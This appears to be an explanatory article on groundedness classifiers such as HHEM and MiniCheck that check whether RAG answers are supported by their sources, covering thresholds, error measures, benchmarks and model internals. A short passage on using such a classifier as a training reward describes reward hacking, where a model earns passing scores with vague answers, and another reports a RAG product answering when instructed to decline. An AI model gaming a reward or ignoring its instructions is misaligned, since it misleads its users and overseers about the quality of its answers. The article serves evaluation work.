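# Groundedness classifiers as pass/fail signals: how HHEM and similar models detect unsupported answers

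## What a groundedness classifier decides and how its errors are counted

A groundedness classifier is a machine-learning model that reads a source and an answer and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how well the source supports the answer. Whoever deploys the classifier picks a threshold. Answers that score below it fail, and the rest pass. One widely used example is HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model from Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents. Developers attach such classifiers to language models because the models sometimes write things that the source document does not contain, even when given the right document.

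### Why answers stray from their passages

Groundedness classifiers are usually used with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a user asks a question, a search component finds passages in a collection, such as a firm's manuals or a body of case law, and the software adds them to the language model's prompt along with the question. The model can then answer using facts that were too recent or too private for its training data, and the reader can check the answer against the passages. But the model can still draw on everything it learned in training, so its answer may not stick to the passages.

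Some errors start with the search. *SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems that run as agents, lists problems such as passages that are on topic but lack the needed fact, documents that conflict, and long prompts in which the model overlooks material in the middle. A model that cannot find the answer in its passages should decline to answer, but Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context* that the strongest models they tested often gave a wrong answer instead.

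Good passages don't guarantee a good answer either. In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) broke questions into sub-questions and had three older models answer each one from the passages only, from passages and memory together, and from memory alone. Retrieval found nothing relevant for 7.0% of the medical sub-questions and 5.8% of the general ones. Far more often, for 28.4% of the medical sub-questions and 42.3% of the general ones, the passages-only answer failed where an answer that could draw on memory succeeded. They interpret this as the model overriding relevant evidence. That may be too strong, because passages that were on topic but incomplete would produce the same pattern.

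The resulting errors can be small. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) paid annotators to mark every unsupported stretch of text in nearly 18,000 responses from six 2023 models, and 43.1% of the responses had at least one. In one case, the source passage recommended weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy for a 3D ultrasound and weeks 24 to 30 for the best pictures, but the response put the start of the best period at week 20. Newer models still produce unsupported claims. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) compares eight systems and finds the lowest rates with GPT-5, but even the best performers sometimes give answers with several unsupported claims.

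### Supported is not the same as true

An answer is supported if every claim in it follows from the given source, so a single unsupported claim makes the whole answer unsupported. Other papers call a supported answer "grounded", "faithful" or "factually consistent". Unsupported content is a hallucination.

A groundedness classifier judges whether the source supports an answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. In Vectara's standard illustration, the source reads "The capital of France is Berlin" and the answer names Paris. The answer is true but unsupported, and the open version of HHEM gives it 0.011. *TRUE* (2022), which compares automatic consistency checks on eleven human-labelled datasets, follows the same rule. It argues that judging a claim against a given text is a better-defined task than judging it against the world, which depends on what the judge knows and believes.

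A groundedness check should fail even a correct answer if the documents don't support it, because a model that fills gaps from memory will do so whether or not its memory is right. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested this in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* on three commercial RAG products, including one from their own company. Of their 1,000 questions, 18 had no answer in the document collection, and they asked each product those 18 three times. The product built on Google's Gemini was instructed to decline when the documents didn't contain the answer, but it answered in 53 of the 54 trials and was right in 33. An accuracy test would credit those 33 answers, but a groundedness check should fail all 53, because nothing in the documents distinguishes the right answers from the wrong ones.

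An answer can also be supported but false, when the source itself is wrong. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, took trivia questions that a model could answer unaided and changed one assertion in the accompanying passage so that it supported a wrong answer. GPT-5.6 switched from its correct answer to the planted one about 20% of the time when told to trust the documents even if they looked mistaken, and about 8% of the time when allowed to rely on its own knowledge. A groundedness classifier that passes the planted answers has made no error, because its task is to check them against the text it was given.

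### Entailment, neutrality and contradiction

Researchers studied the underlying task, natural language inference (NLI), long before RAG. An NLI model receives a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) built one of the main training sets, MultiNLI, in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They showed people a line of text and asked for three new sentences: one definitely correct given the line (entailment), one that might be correct (neutral), and one definitely incorrect (contradiction).

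A groundedness check merges neutral and contradiction into "unsupported". The Paris answer contradicts its source. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* gives an example of the neutral case, in which the source describes the plot of the film *Boyhood* without mentioning who made it, and the summary names a director. Both answers fail a reader who wants only what the source contains. Niu and colleagues found invented details to be considerably more common than contradictions, so a check for contradictions alone would miss most hallucinations.

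Entailment also has a direction. "I am in California" supports "I am in the United States", but the reverse does not hold. An answer may therefore be vaguer than its source but not more specific. A text similarity score cannot test for entailment because it is the same in both directions.

The California example also shows that the line is less sharp than the definitions suggest, because the reader has to know already that California is in the United States. Williams and colleagues told their annotators to use their knowledge of the world. *TRUE* rules out external knowledge, but no one could follow that rule strictly and still understand English. Joren and colleagues try to set the boundary with examples. "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but a further sentence about taking the train from Paris to Marseille does. People disagree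 over such cases. In MultiNLI, all five annotators chose the same label for only 58.2% of the pairs they checked, although an individual's label matched the majority's 88.7% of the time.

### From score to verdict

A developer gives the classifier the source as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis, then compares the resulting score with the threshold. The table applies three thresholds to scores that Vectara publishes for HHEM-2.1-Open.

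| Source (shortened) | Answer (shortened) | Supported? | Score | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France's capital is Berlin | France's capital is Paris | No | 0.011 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Wahlberg was a fan of Manny | Manny was a fan of Wahlberg | No | 0.054 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| I am in the United States | I am in California | No | 0.129 | **Pass** | Fail | Fail |
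| I am in California | I am in the United States | Yes | 0.647 | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |
| A rider jumps over an airplane | A person is outdoors on a horse | Yes | 0.897 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The bold entries show the two possible errors. At a threshold of 0.1 the classifier passes an unsupported answer, which is a false pass, and at 0.7 it fails a supported one, which is a false fail. Raising the threshold reduces false passes but increases false fails, and lowering it does the opposite. Replacing the classifier can also change a verdict. The *Boyhood* summary scored 0.98 on the first open version of HHEM and 0.26 on HHEM-2.1, so at a threshold of 0.5 the upgrade alone turned a pass into a fail.

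### Counting the errors

Suppose people have labelled 100 answers and found 20 unsupported. A classifier then gives its verdicts on the same 100.

| | Classifier fails it | Classifier passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 15 | 5 (false passes) | 20 |
| Supported | 8 (false fails) | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

This is a confusion matrix, and all the common accuracy measures are calculated from its four inner cells. The class to detect is "unsupported".

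| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of unsupported answers that fail | 15 / 20 | 75% |
| Specificity | Share of supported answers that pass | 72 / 80 | 90% |
| Precision | Share of failed answers that really are unsupported | 15 / 23 | 65% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 15 / (2 × 15 + 8 + 5) | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and specificity | (75% + 90%) / 2 | 82.5% |

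Plain accuracy would be 87%, since 87 verdicts are right. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that passed everything would reach 80% on these answers. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing, which is why most comparisons of classifiers report balanced accuracy. For someone reading an answer that has passed, the relevant number is the share of passed answers that are supported. Here that is 72 of 77, or 93.5%, compared with 80% before any check. Both this share and precision change with the base rate, the share of answers that are unsupported to begin with.

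Papers differ on which class they set out to detect, and the choice can hide a weak classifier. If "supported" were the target in the example above, the same verdicts would give a recall of 90%, a precision of 93.5% and an F1 of 92%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) treats grounded responses as the positive class when testing LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to decide whether a response is supported. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the older judges tested, had a recall of 98.8% and an F1 of 89.1% on 320 human-rated responses, but its F1 for ungrounded responses was 24.7%. The published percentages imply that it caught about 10 of the 68 ungrounded responses, a recall of 15% as defined in the table above. Cheng and colleagues guarded against this by choosing their judges on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

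Vectara's *HHEM v2* mixes the conventions. It defines "positive" as consistent with the source when it explains its scores, then reports precision and recall for hallucinations. On one set of summaries, precision was 81% and recall was 11%, so that version was usually right when it failed a summary but missed nearly 90% of the unsupported ones.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen supported answer scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Random scores give 50% and a perfect ordering gives 100%. The value is the same whether the goal is to detect supported or unsupported answers. *TRUE* uses AUROC because it requires no threshold, but verdicts do depend on a threshold, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that any particular verdict is correct. The five pairs scored earlier have an AUROC of 100%, since both supported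 answers score higher than all three unsupported ones, but two of the three thresholds still produce an error.

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers scoring 0.8 are supported. Raw scores are rarely calibrated. Vectara found that HHEM v2's raw scores clustered near 0 and 1, and adjusted them against human-labelled data until they could be used as probabilities. Calibration is separate from ranking, since halving every calibrated score would make the probabilities wrong without changing AUROC, which depends only on how the answers are ranked.

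All these measures assume that the human labels are correct, but human labels contain errors too. In RAGTruth, the two annotators of each response agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it contained a hallucination. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original labels with a revised set and finds 676 responses that were originally labelled as free of hallucinations but contain at least one unsupported passage under the revised labels. Of all the newly marked passages, 39% were generalisations broader than the source supported and 25% were numerical or logical errors. In one, the source had 100 people falling ill (95 passengers and 5 crew), but the response had 100 passengers and 5 crew. Under the original labels, a classifier that caught this error would have been marked as giving a false fail.

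### Counting, gating and rewarding

How much an error matters depends on how the verdict is used. The simplest use is to run a language model on many documents and report the share of its answers that fail. In that share, answers wrongly failed and answers wrongly passed partly cancel out. The classifier in the example gets 13 answers wrong, but it fails 23 where 20 are unsupported, so its estimate of the hallucination rate is tolerable, at 23% instead of 20%.

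When the classifier is used as a gate, its verdict determines whether an answer is released, rewritten, withheld or sent to a person, and wrong passes don't cancel out wrong failures. Five unsupported answers reach readers marked as passing, and eight supported ones are withheld or sent back for rewriting.

The verdict can also serve as a reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains a model to raise. The classifier's error rates can then change, because training changes the answers and favours any that pass, including those passed by mistake. Raising the reward without learning the intended behaviour is known as reward hacking, and it can happen even when the classifier makes no errors. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told only that the company "faced challenges". The source fully supports that answer,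 so a test of support alone would pass it. The researchers therefore added a separate check to disqualify such answers.

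## MiniCheck and the entailment models before it

The NLI models of the late 2010s learned from pairs of single sentences, such as those in MultiNLI, but a groundedness check may have to compare a whole paragraph with a source of a thousand words. In early attempts to use the models this way, one off-the-shelf model told consistent news summaries from inconsistent ones with 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing, and choosing the summary with the best NLI score could increase the number of errors. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) describe both failures, attribute them to the difference in length, and address it by giving the model only sentences.

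### SummaC: every sentence against every sentence

Their example is a four-sentence news passage with a three-sentence summary, and the last summary sentence has no basis in the passage. Given both texts whole, a good NLI model put the probability of entailment at 0.91. SummaC splits the texts and runs the model on all twelve sentence pairs, which gives these entailment scores:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
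|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

SummaC keeps the highest score in each column, because one supporting sentence is enough and the rest of the source is usually about something else. It then averages the three scores: (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67. The 0.04 in the third column identifies the unsupported sentence, without which the summary would score 0.985.

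Splitting both texts raised the balanced accuracy of a model trained on MultiNLI alone from 56.4% to 70.3% on six sets of human-labelled summaries. Another model, trained on MultiNLI and the VitaminC dataset, scored 72.1% with or without splitting. VitaminC pairs claims with Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual edit, so a small change in wording often reverses the label. Length was therefore only part of the problem, and suitable training data could make up for much of it.

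Splitting the source into single sentences also means the model can't detect support for a claim that combines two of them. Giving the MultiNLI model two source sentences at a time helped slightly (71.2%). A second version of SummaC did best, at 74.4%. It replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses the whole column of scores.

### Larger models and longer passages

*TRUE* gave its NLI model the whole source but used a much bigger model. It fine-tuned T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, on Adversarial NLI, a dataset of examples that people wrote to fool earlier models. The model's AUROC averaged 81.5% over nine datasets of summaries, dialogue and paraphrases. SummaC reached 81.4%. A method that turns the answer into questions and checks whether the source gives the same answers reached 80.7%, and no other method exceeded 72.2%. Entailment models could evidently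 handle tasks they had not been trained on. Averaging the top three methods' scores for each example raised the AUROC to 86.0%, so the three made different mistakes.

All three methods did worse on sources longer than about 200 words, and they missed small errors. One source described "philately" as the English version of a French word, and all three misjudged a response that described "philately" itself as French.

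In 2023 Yuheng Zha and three colleagues released AlignScore, which works with passages between these two extremes. According to *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 words, scores each answer sentence against every chunk and keeps the best score. The model can therefore combine evidence from several sentences in the same chunk. It has only 355 million parameters, but it was trained on 4.7 million examples from question answering, fact verification and summarisation as well as NLI.

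Tang and colleagues compared these methods on a new benchmark, LLM-AggreFact. It combines ten existing datasets in which people judged whether a document supports a claim, usually a single sentence written by a language model. The documents include news articles, interviews, council meetings and web pages cited by search engines, and their average length ranges from about 100 to more than 1,800 words, depending on the dataset. A partly supported claim counts as unsupported. A model's overall score is the unweighted average of its balanced accuracy on each dataset. AlignScore scored 70.4%, the simpler version of SummaC 67.9%, and an 11-billion-parameter model from the *TRUE* researchers, trained on a mix of NLI datasets, 61.0%.

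An example from an interview about flight delays shows why these claims are hard to check. According to the summary sentence, some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the interview, the expert accepts weather as an excuse and rejects only labour problems. To catch the error, a checker must separate the facts in the sentence and connect remarks by two speakers.

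### How MiniCheck's training data make it combine facts

NLI datasets contain few such cases, and people had labelled too few real model errors to train on, so Tang and colleagues used two methods to generate training examples with GPT-4.

One method starts from about 400 claims on Wikipedia. One claim is that more than 5,000 people from a migrant caravan were in the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000. A language model splits the claim into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only when combined. For the stadium's capacity, the first sentence is that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people, and the second is that a renovation doubled its capacity. GPT-4 then combines all the sentences into a short article that doesn't state the facts themselves. The article supports the claim without including the number 3,000.

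To produce an unsupported example, GPT-4 writes the article again with one of the sentences left out. The researchers also label parts of the claim separately:

| What the article contains | "Over 5,000 were staying there" | "It has a capacity of 3,000" | Whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| No size for the group | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
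| The renovation, but not the old capacity | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

The same claim is labeled supported with one article and unsupported with another that uses nearly the same words. A model can't learn these labels from word overlap or from how plausible a claim sounds, so it has to check each fact. Leaving a sentence out of an article often didn't make the claim unsupported. GPT-4 checked the rewritten articles and found that 53% still supported the claim, and the researchers discarded those.

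The other method uses real documents so that the model doesn't adapt too closely to GPT-4's prose. The researchers split about 300 news articles into three parts each and had GPT-4 summarise each part in one sentence. They then deleted sentences from the part one at a time and had GPT-4 check which facts in the summary the remaining text still supported. They also paired each summary with the other two parts of its article, which sometimes support it indirectly.

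Each method produced 7,000 examples. Three of the researchers labelled 80 of them by hand, and the labels they agreed on matched the automatic ones only about 80% of the time. The training data still helped, and the elaborate procedure for generating it mattered more than the label errors. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4 to insert errors into summary sentences, a model trained on the results did worse than chance on held-out examples from the Wikipedia method.

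### Accuracy and cost against GPT-4

Tang and colleagues trained three models, two with 355 million parameters and one with 770 million. The largest, MiniCheck-FT5, is a version of Google's Flan-T5 trained on the 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 difficult ones from Adversarial NLI. It scored 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 74.1% for Claude 3 Opus. Checking the benchmark's 13,000 test claims cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 in GPU time with MiniCheck. At that price, a checker can also serve as a reward in training, which requires scoring many answers.

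The price gap comes partly from making a separate call for every sentence. On two dialogue datasets, GPT-4 was about as accurate when it judged all the sentences of a summary in one call, which cut the cost from $16.70 to $6.72. This works only when all the sentences share a source.

Without the synthetic examples, the same Flan-T5 model scored 59.9%, almost 15 points lower. Both scores used a threshold of 0.5 on every dataset. When the threshold was chosen separately for each dataset, the model without synthetic data reached 69.1% and MiniCheck 75.1%. So the synthetic data added about six points by improving the model's ability to tell supported claims from unsupported ones, and about nine by making 0.5 a sensible cut-off on every dataset.

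### LLM-AggreFact in 2025 and 2026

The benchmark now has a public leaderboard. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* announced it, with RAGTruth added as an eleventh dataset and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger, 7-billion-parameter relative of MiniCheck from Bespoke Labs, in first place. By mid-November 2026, the top five models were all "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of generating text. Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max led with 79.5%, followed by Cloudflare's Clef (79.0%), Perplexity's Decider and TypeSafe's Jev (both 78.7%) and Liquid AI's d1-ultra (78.5%).

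Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report these rankings in *GauntletScore*, along with 79.5% for their own commercial product. The product breaks a claim into parts, asks up to three models about them, and accepts a contradiction only if two models agree. They have a commercial interest in the result, but they froze the system before the test, ran the test once and published every verdict. The product's 95% confidence interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, so the order of the leading systems means little.

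The newer averages include RAGTruth, on which most of these systems score well. Averaging only the ten original datasets allows a fair comparison with 2024:

| Checker | Year | Parameters | News summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | Wikipedia citations (WiCE) | Experts' questions (ExpertQA) | Ten-dataset average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 2023 | 355 million | 52.4% | 66.0% | 58.3% | 70.4% |
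| MiniCheck-FT5 | 2024 | 770 million | 69.9% | 72.2% | 59.0% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | Undisclosed | 66.7% | 80.4% | 59.2% | 75.3% |
| nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 27 billion | 67.6% | 87.1% | 60.4% | 78.4% |
| GauntletScore | 2026 | Several models | 76.5% | 81.9% | 60.0% | 78.7% |

Two and a half years after MiniCheck, a model 35 times larger scored less than four points higher on average. The gain was large on WiCE, where the claims are Wikipedia sentences and the documents are the pages they cite, but there was almost none on ExpertQA. Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. The *TRUE* researchers re-read 80 examples that their three best methods all got wrong and found that the human label was mistaken in 35 of them, compared with 10 of 100 in a random sample.

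A classifier with a balanced accuracy near 78% can also pass many unsupported claims. Hobbs and Hinson tested two commercial decision models, each used alone with one question per claim. Both passed 88–89% of the supported claims but caught only about 66% of the unsupported ones. GauntletScore caught 77% of the unsupported claims and passed 82% of the supported ones.

Smaller comparisons put MiniCheck close to reasoning models. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports that, on data from LLM-AggreFact, MiniCheck averages 85.8 over eleven datasets, between OpenAI's o3-mini at 87.0 and o1 at 84.4. Those scores are much higher than the leaderboard's (78.8 for MiniCheck on ExpertQA), so only the order is informative. *ThinknCheck* (2026) also keeps the checker small, but trains it to write a few sentences of reasoning before answering yes or no.

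Specialised subjects remain a weakness. *FISCAL* (2025) reports 71.7% plain accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on synthetic claims about financial documents. Further training on similar data raised this to 86.7%, but accuracy rose by only 6.4 and 4.0 points on two financial datasets from other sources, so most of the improvement was specific to the synthetic data.

### Combining sentence verdicts

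A checker that scores individual sentences needs a rule for combining those scores into a verdict on the whole answer. In the SummaC example, the minimum score is 0.04, the mean is 0.67, and two-thirds of the sentences score above 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the summary fails on the minimum but passes on the mean. The minimum is the better fit if one unsupported claim makes the whole answer fail. With the mean, high-scoring sentences can offset an unsupported one, especially in longer answers. For example, nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04 average 0.89.

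Yet when Laban and colleagues tried each rule, the mean gave a balanced accuracy of 72.1% and the minimum 68.8%. Their NLI model sometimes gave a supported sentence a very low score, for instance when the sentence merged two source sentences, and under the minimum rule the lowest sentence score becomes the score for the whole summary. Most of their summaries had three sentences or fewer, and the problem is worse for longer answers.

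Suppose a checker wrongly fails 3% of supported sentences, its errors are independent, and an answer passes only if every sentence passes. An answer with 20 supported sentences then passes with probability 0.97^20, or about 54%. The table shows the share of fully supported answers that pass at other lengths and error rates. The last column uses roughly the rate at which the two commercial decision models wrongly failed claims on LLM-AggreFact.

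| Sentences in the answer | 1% false fails per sentence | 3% | 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 56% |
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 31% |
| 20 | 82% | 54% | 10% |
| 40 | 67% | 30% | 1% |

Real errors tend to cluster, because a source that is hard to read causes errors on many sentences at once. More answers then have no false fails, so these figures are pessimistic. Even so, if errors were independent, passing 90% of supported 20-sentence answers would require a false-fail rate of about 0.5% per sentence.

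A more lenient rule passes answers with a few failed sentences, but it also lets real errors through. The next table assumes that the 3% checker catches two-thirds of unsupported sentences. It compares 20-sentence answers that are fully supported with 20-sentence answers that contain one unsupported sentence.

| Rule for passing the answer | Supported answers that pass | Answers with one error that fail | Balanced accuracy |
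|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 sentences pass | 54% | 81% | 68% |
| At least 19 pass | 88% | 33% | 60% |
| At least 18 pass | 98% | 8% | 53% |

This checker has a balanced accuracy of 82% on single sentences, and every rule in the table lowers it. The strict rule comes closest. It fails 81% of the flawed answers, but the checker detects the flawed sentence in only 67%. The other 14% fail by chance, because the checker wrongly flagged a sentence that was fine, so a developer who sends the failed sentence back for rewriting would be correcting the wrong one.

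The share of supported claims is more useful as a score than as a pass/fail verdict. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) uses it to grade long answers, so a biography with one invented date scores better than one that is mostly invented. It counts facts instead of sentences, which multiplies the number of checks. According to Tang and colleagues, each biography of 110–150 words contains 26–41 facts, and checking every fact against five documents takes 130–205 model calls.

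### Splitting sentences into claims

Counting facts requires first rewriting each sentence as several short claims, usually with a language model. The airline sentence becomes four claims: airlines blame weather, airlines blame labour problems, experts dispute the weather excuse, and experts dispute the labour excuse. Only the third is wrong, and a checker can now flag it separately.

Tang and colleagues tested whether splitting sentences into claims also makes verdicts more accurate. They counted a sentence as supported only if all its claims passed. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, while its cost doubled to $212. AlignScore gained 1.1 points, but MiniCheck-FT5 lost 1.4. MiniCheck is already trained to check several facts at once, and each extra claim adds another chance of wrongly failing a supported sentence.

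Taking a sentence out of its answer can also leave a pronoun with nothing to refer to. "She resigned in May" can't be checked if the source mentions two women. The usual fix is decontextualisation, in which a language model rewrites the claim to stand alone. When Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 do this, it changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset. Accuracy did not improve. GPT-4 stayed at 75.3% and MiniCheck-FT5 fell to 74.1%, probably because the benchmark supplies a document on the right subject, so a checker can usually guess who "she" is. A search engine looking for evidence doesn't start with such a document, and Tang and colleagues still recommend decontextualisation in that case.

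Splitting an answer into claims can also easily drop qualifiers. If an answer says that a drug halved tumour growth in mice, a careless split yields "the drug halved tumour growth". A source that reports only on mice doesn't support that broader claim, so the checker may fail a supported answer. Losing the link between two facts causes the opposite error, in which an unsupported answer passes. Suppose a source mentions that a river flooded and that a factory closed, and the answer says the factory closed because of the flood. If the split yields only "the river flooded" and "the factory closed", both claims pass and the invented cause is never checked.

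Some sentences have no single correct split. One claim in MiniCheck's training data is that a woman "lived with and later married James Ballard in Spean Bridge". The generated passage mentions only that the couple lived there after the wedding, so the verdict depends on whether the split also places the wedding in Spean Bridge.

GauntletScore checks claims in parts, which helps it catch unsupported summaries but also makes it reject more supported claims, although its use of several models contributes to both effects. On AggreFact-CNN, where each "claim" is a summary of several sentences, it caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models caught 21 when checking each summary whole. It passed nearly as many of the supported summaries as that model did (95% against 97%). On WiCE, where most claims are single sentences, it passed 71% of the supported claims, against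 88% for the same component model alone. Hobbs and Hinson sampled its errors on WiCE and found that most came from strictness, such as rejecting a fair paraphrase or failing a claim over a trivial missing detail.

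## HHEM: one score for a source and an answer

HHEM takes the whole source and the whole answer together as input and returns one score, so it needs neither a rule for combining sentence verdicts nor a language model to break sentences into claims. It may also catch errors that arise from how sentences connect. Vectara's *Automating Hallucination Detection* describes an article in which the US drug regulator approves an Ebola vaccine and scientists doubt that a COVID-19 vaccine will be ready that year. The summary repeats both points but writes "they" for the scientists, so the doubts seem to come from the regulator. A checker that scores each sentence separately could pass both. The drawback of a single score is that it doesn't show which sentence made an answer fail.

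### From two texts to one number

Vectara has released the weights of two versions of HHEM. The newer one, HHEM-2.1-Open, was released in 2024 under the Apache 2.0 licence. It has about 110 million parameters, a seventh as many as MiniCheck-FT5, and the download is 439 megabytes.

The software first joins the two texts in a fixed template. The template starts with a padding token and the prompt "Determine if the hypothesis is true given the premise?", followed by the source, labelled "Premise", and the answer, labelled "Hypothesis". The template omits the user's question, so HHEM can't assess whether an answer addresses it, and a bare "Yes" or "In 1998" contains almost nothing to check.

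The joined text goes into Flan-T5-base, a small relative of the model behind MiniCheck-FT5. According to Familiar Tools' *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)*, a conversion of the model that runs without Python, HHEM uses only the encoder, the half of T5 that reads text. The encoder turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, using information from the whole joined text. A small final layer converts each vector into two numbers, one for "hallucinated" and one for "consistent". HHEM keeps only the pair at the first position, which holds the padding token.

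If *u* is the number for "hallucinated" and *s* the number for "consistent", the score is

score = e^s / (e^u + e^s)

The score depends only on the difference between the two numbers. It is 0.5 when they are equal, 0.7 when the number for "consistent" is 0.85 higher, and 0.9 when it is 2.2 higher.

HHEM computes the score in one pass through a small model. Vectara says this takes about 1.5 seconds for a 2,000-token input on a modern desktop processor and uses less than 600 megabytes of memory. For the commercial HHEM-2.1, Vectara reports 0.6 seconds for 4,096 tokens on a consumer graphics card. RAGAS, a toolkit that uses a language model to check an answer claim by claim, took up to 35 seconds for the same length with GPT-4. HHEM is fast enough for a developer to score every answer before the user sees it.

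### Seven example scores

The model card for HHEM-2.1-Open lists scores for seven pairs, five of which are in the earlier threshold table. In one of the other two, the source describes a man with blond hair and a brown shirt drinking from a public fountain, and the answer describes a blond man in a brown shirt reading a book. This pair has the lowest score of the seven, 0.005, even though most of the words match. In the other, a boy jumps on a skateboard in the middle of a red bridge, and the answer describes him skating "down the sidewalk on a red bridge", which scores 0.185. Some people might accept this answer, since bridges can have sidewalks, but the source doesn't mention one.

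At a threshold of 0.5, HHEM classifies all seven examples on the model card correctly. At 0.7, it fails the correct inference from California to the United States, which scores 0.647. At 0.9, the example of the rider on the horse fails too, so none of the seven passes.

The California score may be low because the answer relies on geography that the source doesn't state, and HHEM's training discourages the use of outside knowledge. This is a guess, because HHEM outputs a score without an explanation. Ordinary answers often rely on outside knowledge in this way, for instance when a source names amoxicillin and the answer calls it an antibiotic. If a developer raises the threshold to be safe, these harmless generalisations may be the first supported answers to fail.

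Scores also don't measure how bad an error is. Vectara's *Quality and Evaluation*, the reference page for its commercial service, shows a request in which the sources place the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the answer places it in Berlin. The sample response gives a score of 0.23, which is higher than the score of any unsupported pair on the open model's card. The sample may be only an illustration, but if the score is real, a threshold of 0.2 would pass a direct contradiction.

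### From HHEM-1.0 to HHEM-2.3

| Version | Availability | Underlying model | Input limit | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 | Open | DeBERTa-v3-base, 184 million parameters | 512 tokens | English |
| HHEM-2.0 ("v2") | Vectara's platform | Undisclosed | None fixed | 3 |
| HHEM-2.1 | Vectara's platform | Undisclosed | None fixed | 3 or more |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Open | Flan-T5-base, 110 million parameters | None fixed | English |
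| HHEM-2.3 | Vectara's platform | Undisclosed | None fixed | 11 |

HHEM-1.0 came out in November 2023. Vectara built it on a Microsoft language model and lists NLI, fact-checking and paraphrase datasets for it, including MultiNLI and VitaminC. The source and the answer together had to fit within 512 tokens, roughly 400 words, which is too little for most uses of RAG. HHEM-2.0 removed the limit in April 2024 and added German and French. HHEM-2.1 followed later that year, along with the open version.

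Vectara's *Evaluate Factual Consistency API Definition* lists version 2.2 as the default, but Vectara has since replaced it with 2.3, the newest version in its current documentation. Requests for 2.2 now return scores from 2.3 instead of an error. Old programs therefore keep running, but they apply any threshold a developer tuned on 2.2 to the scores of a different model.

Vectara describes the platform's scores as calibrated, a claim it first made for HHEM-2.0. Vectara's *Hallucination evaluation* suggests 0.5 as a starting threshold. If the scores are calibrated, an answer that scores just above 0.5 has about a 50% chance of containing something unsupported.

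The evidence for the original claim is weak. Vectara calibrated HHEM-2.0 on the test split of AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled summaries, and on the summaries in RAGTruth, then reported the model's accuracy on the same two benchmarks. Because the scores were adjusted to fit those labels, a match there is little reason to expect one on, say, insurance contracts, where both the documents and the base rate are different.

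### What a threshold of 0.5 catches

The low recall mentioned earlier for HHEM-2.0 (10.8%, with a precision of 81.5%) comes from RAGTruth's summaries. For HHEM-2.1-Open on the same summaries, the model card gives a recall of 31.9% and a precision of 75.6%. These percentages fit the benchmark's 900 test summaries (150 articles, each summarised by six models) if 204 of them are unsupported. The same total fits the results that Niu and colleagues published for two checkers of their own, so the percentages can be turned back into counts:

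| Checker | Unsupported summaries it fails (of 204) | Supported summaries it fails (of 696) | Share of passed summaries that are supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 77% |
| HHEM-1.0 | 19 | 18 | 79% |
| HHEM-2.0 | 22 | 5 | 79% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 65 | 21 | 83% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version (Vectara's test) | 55 | 12 | 82% |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned on RAGTruth (Niu and colleagues) | 112 | 63 | 87% |
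| GPT-4-turbo (Niu and colleagues) | 199 | about 433 | 98% |

Summaries that passed HHEM-2.0 were barely more likely to be supported than summaries overall (79% versus 77%). HHEM-2.1-Open caught three times as many unsupported summaries as HHEM-2.0, but it still passed 139 of the 204 unsupported ones.

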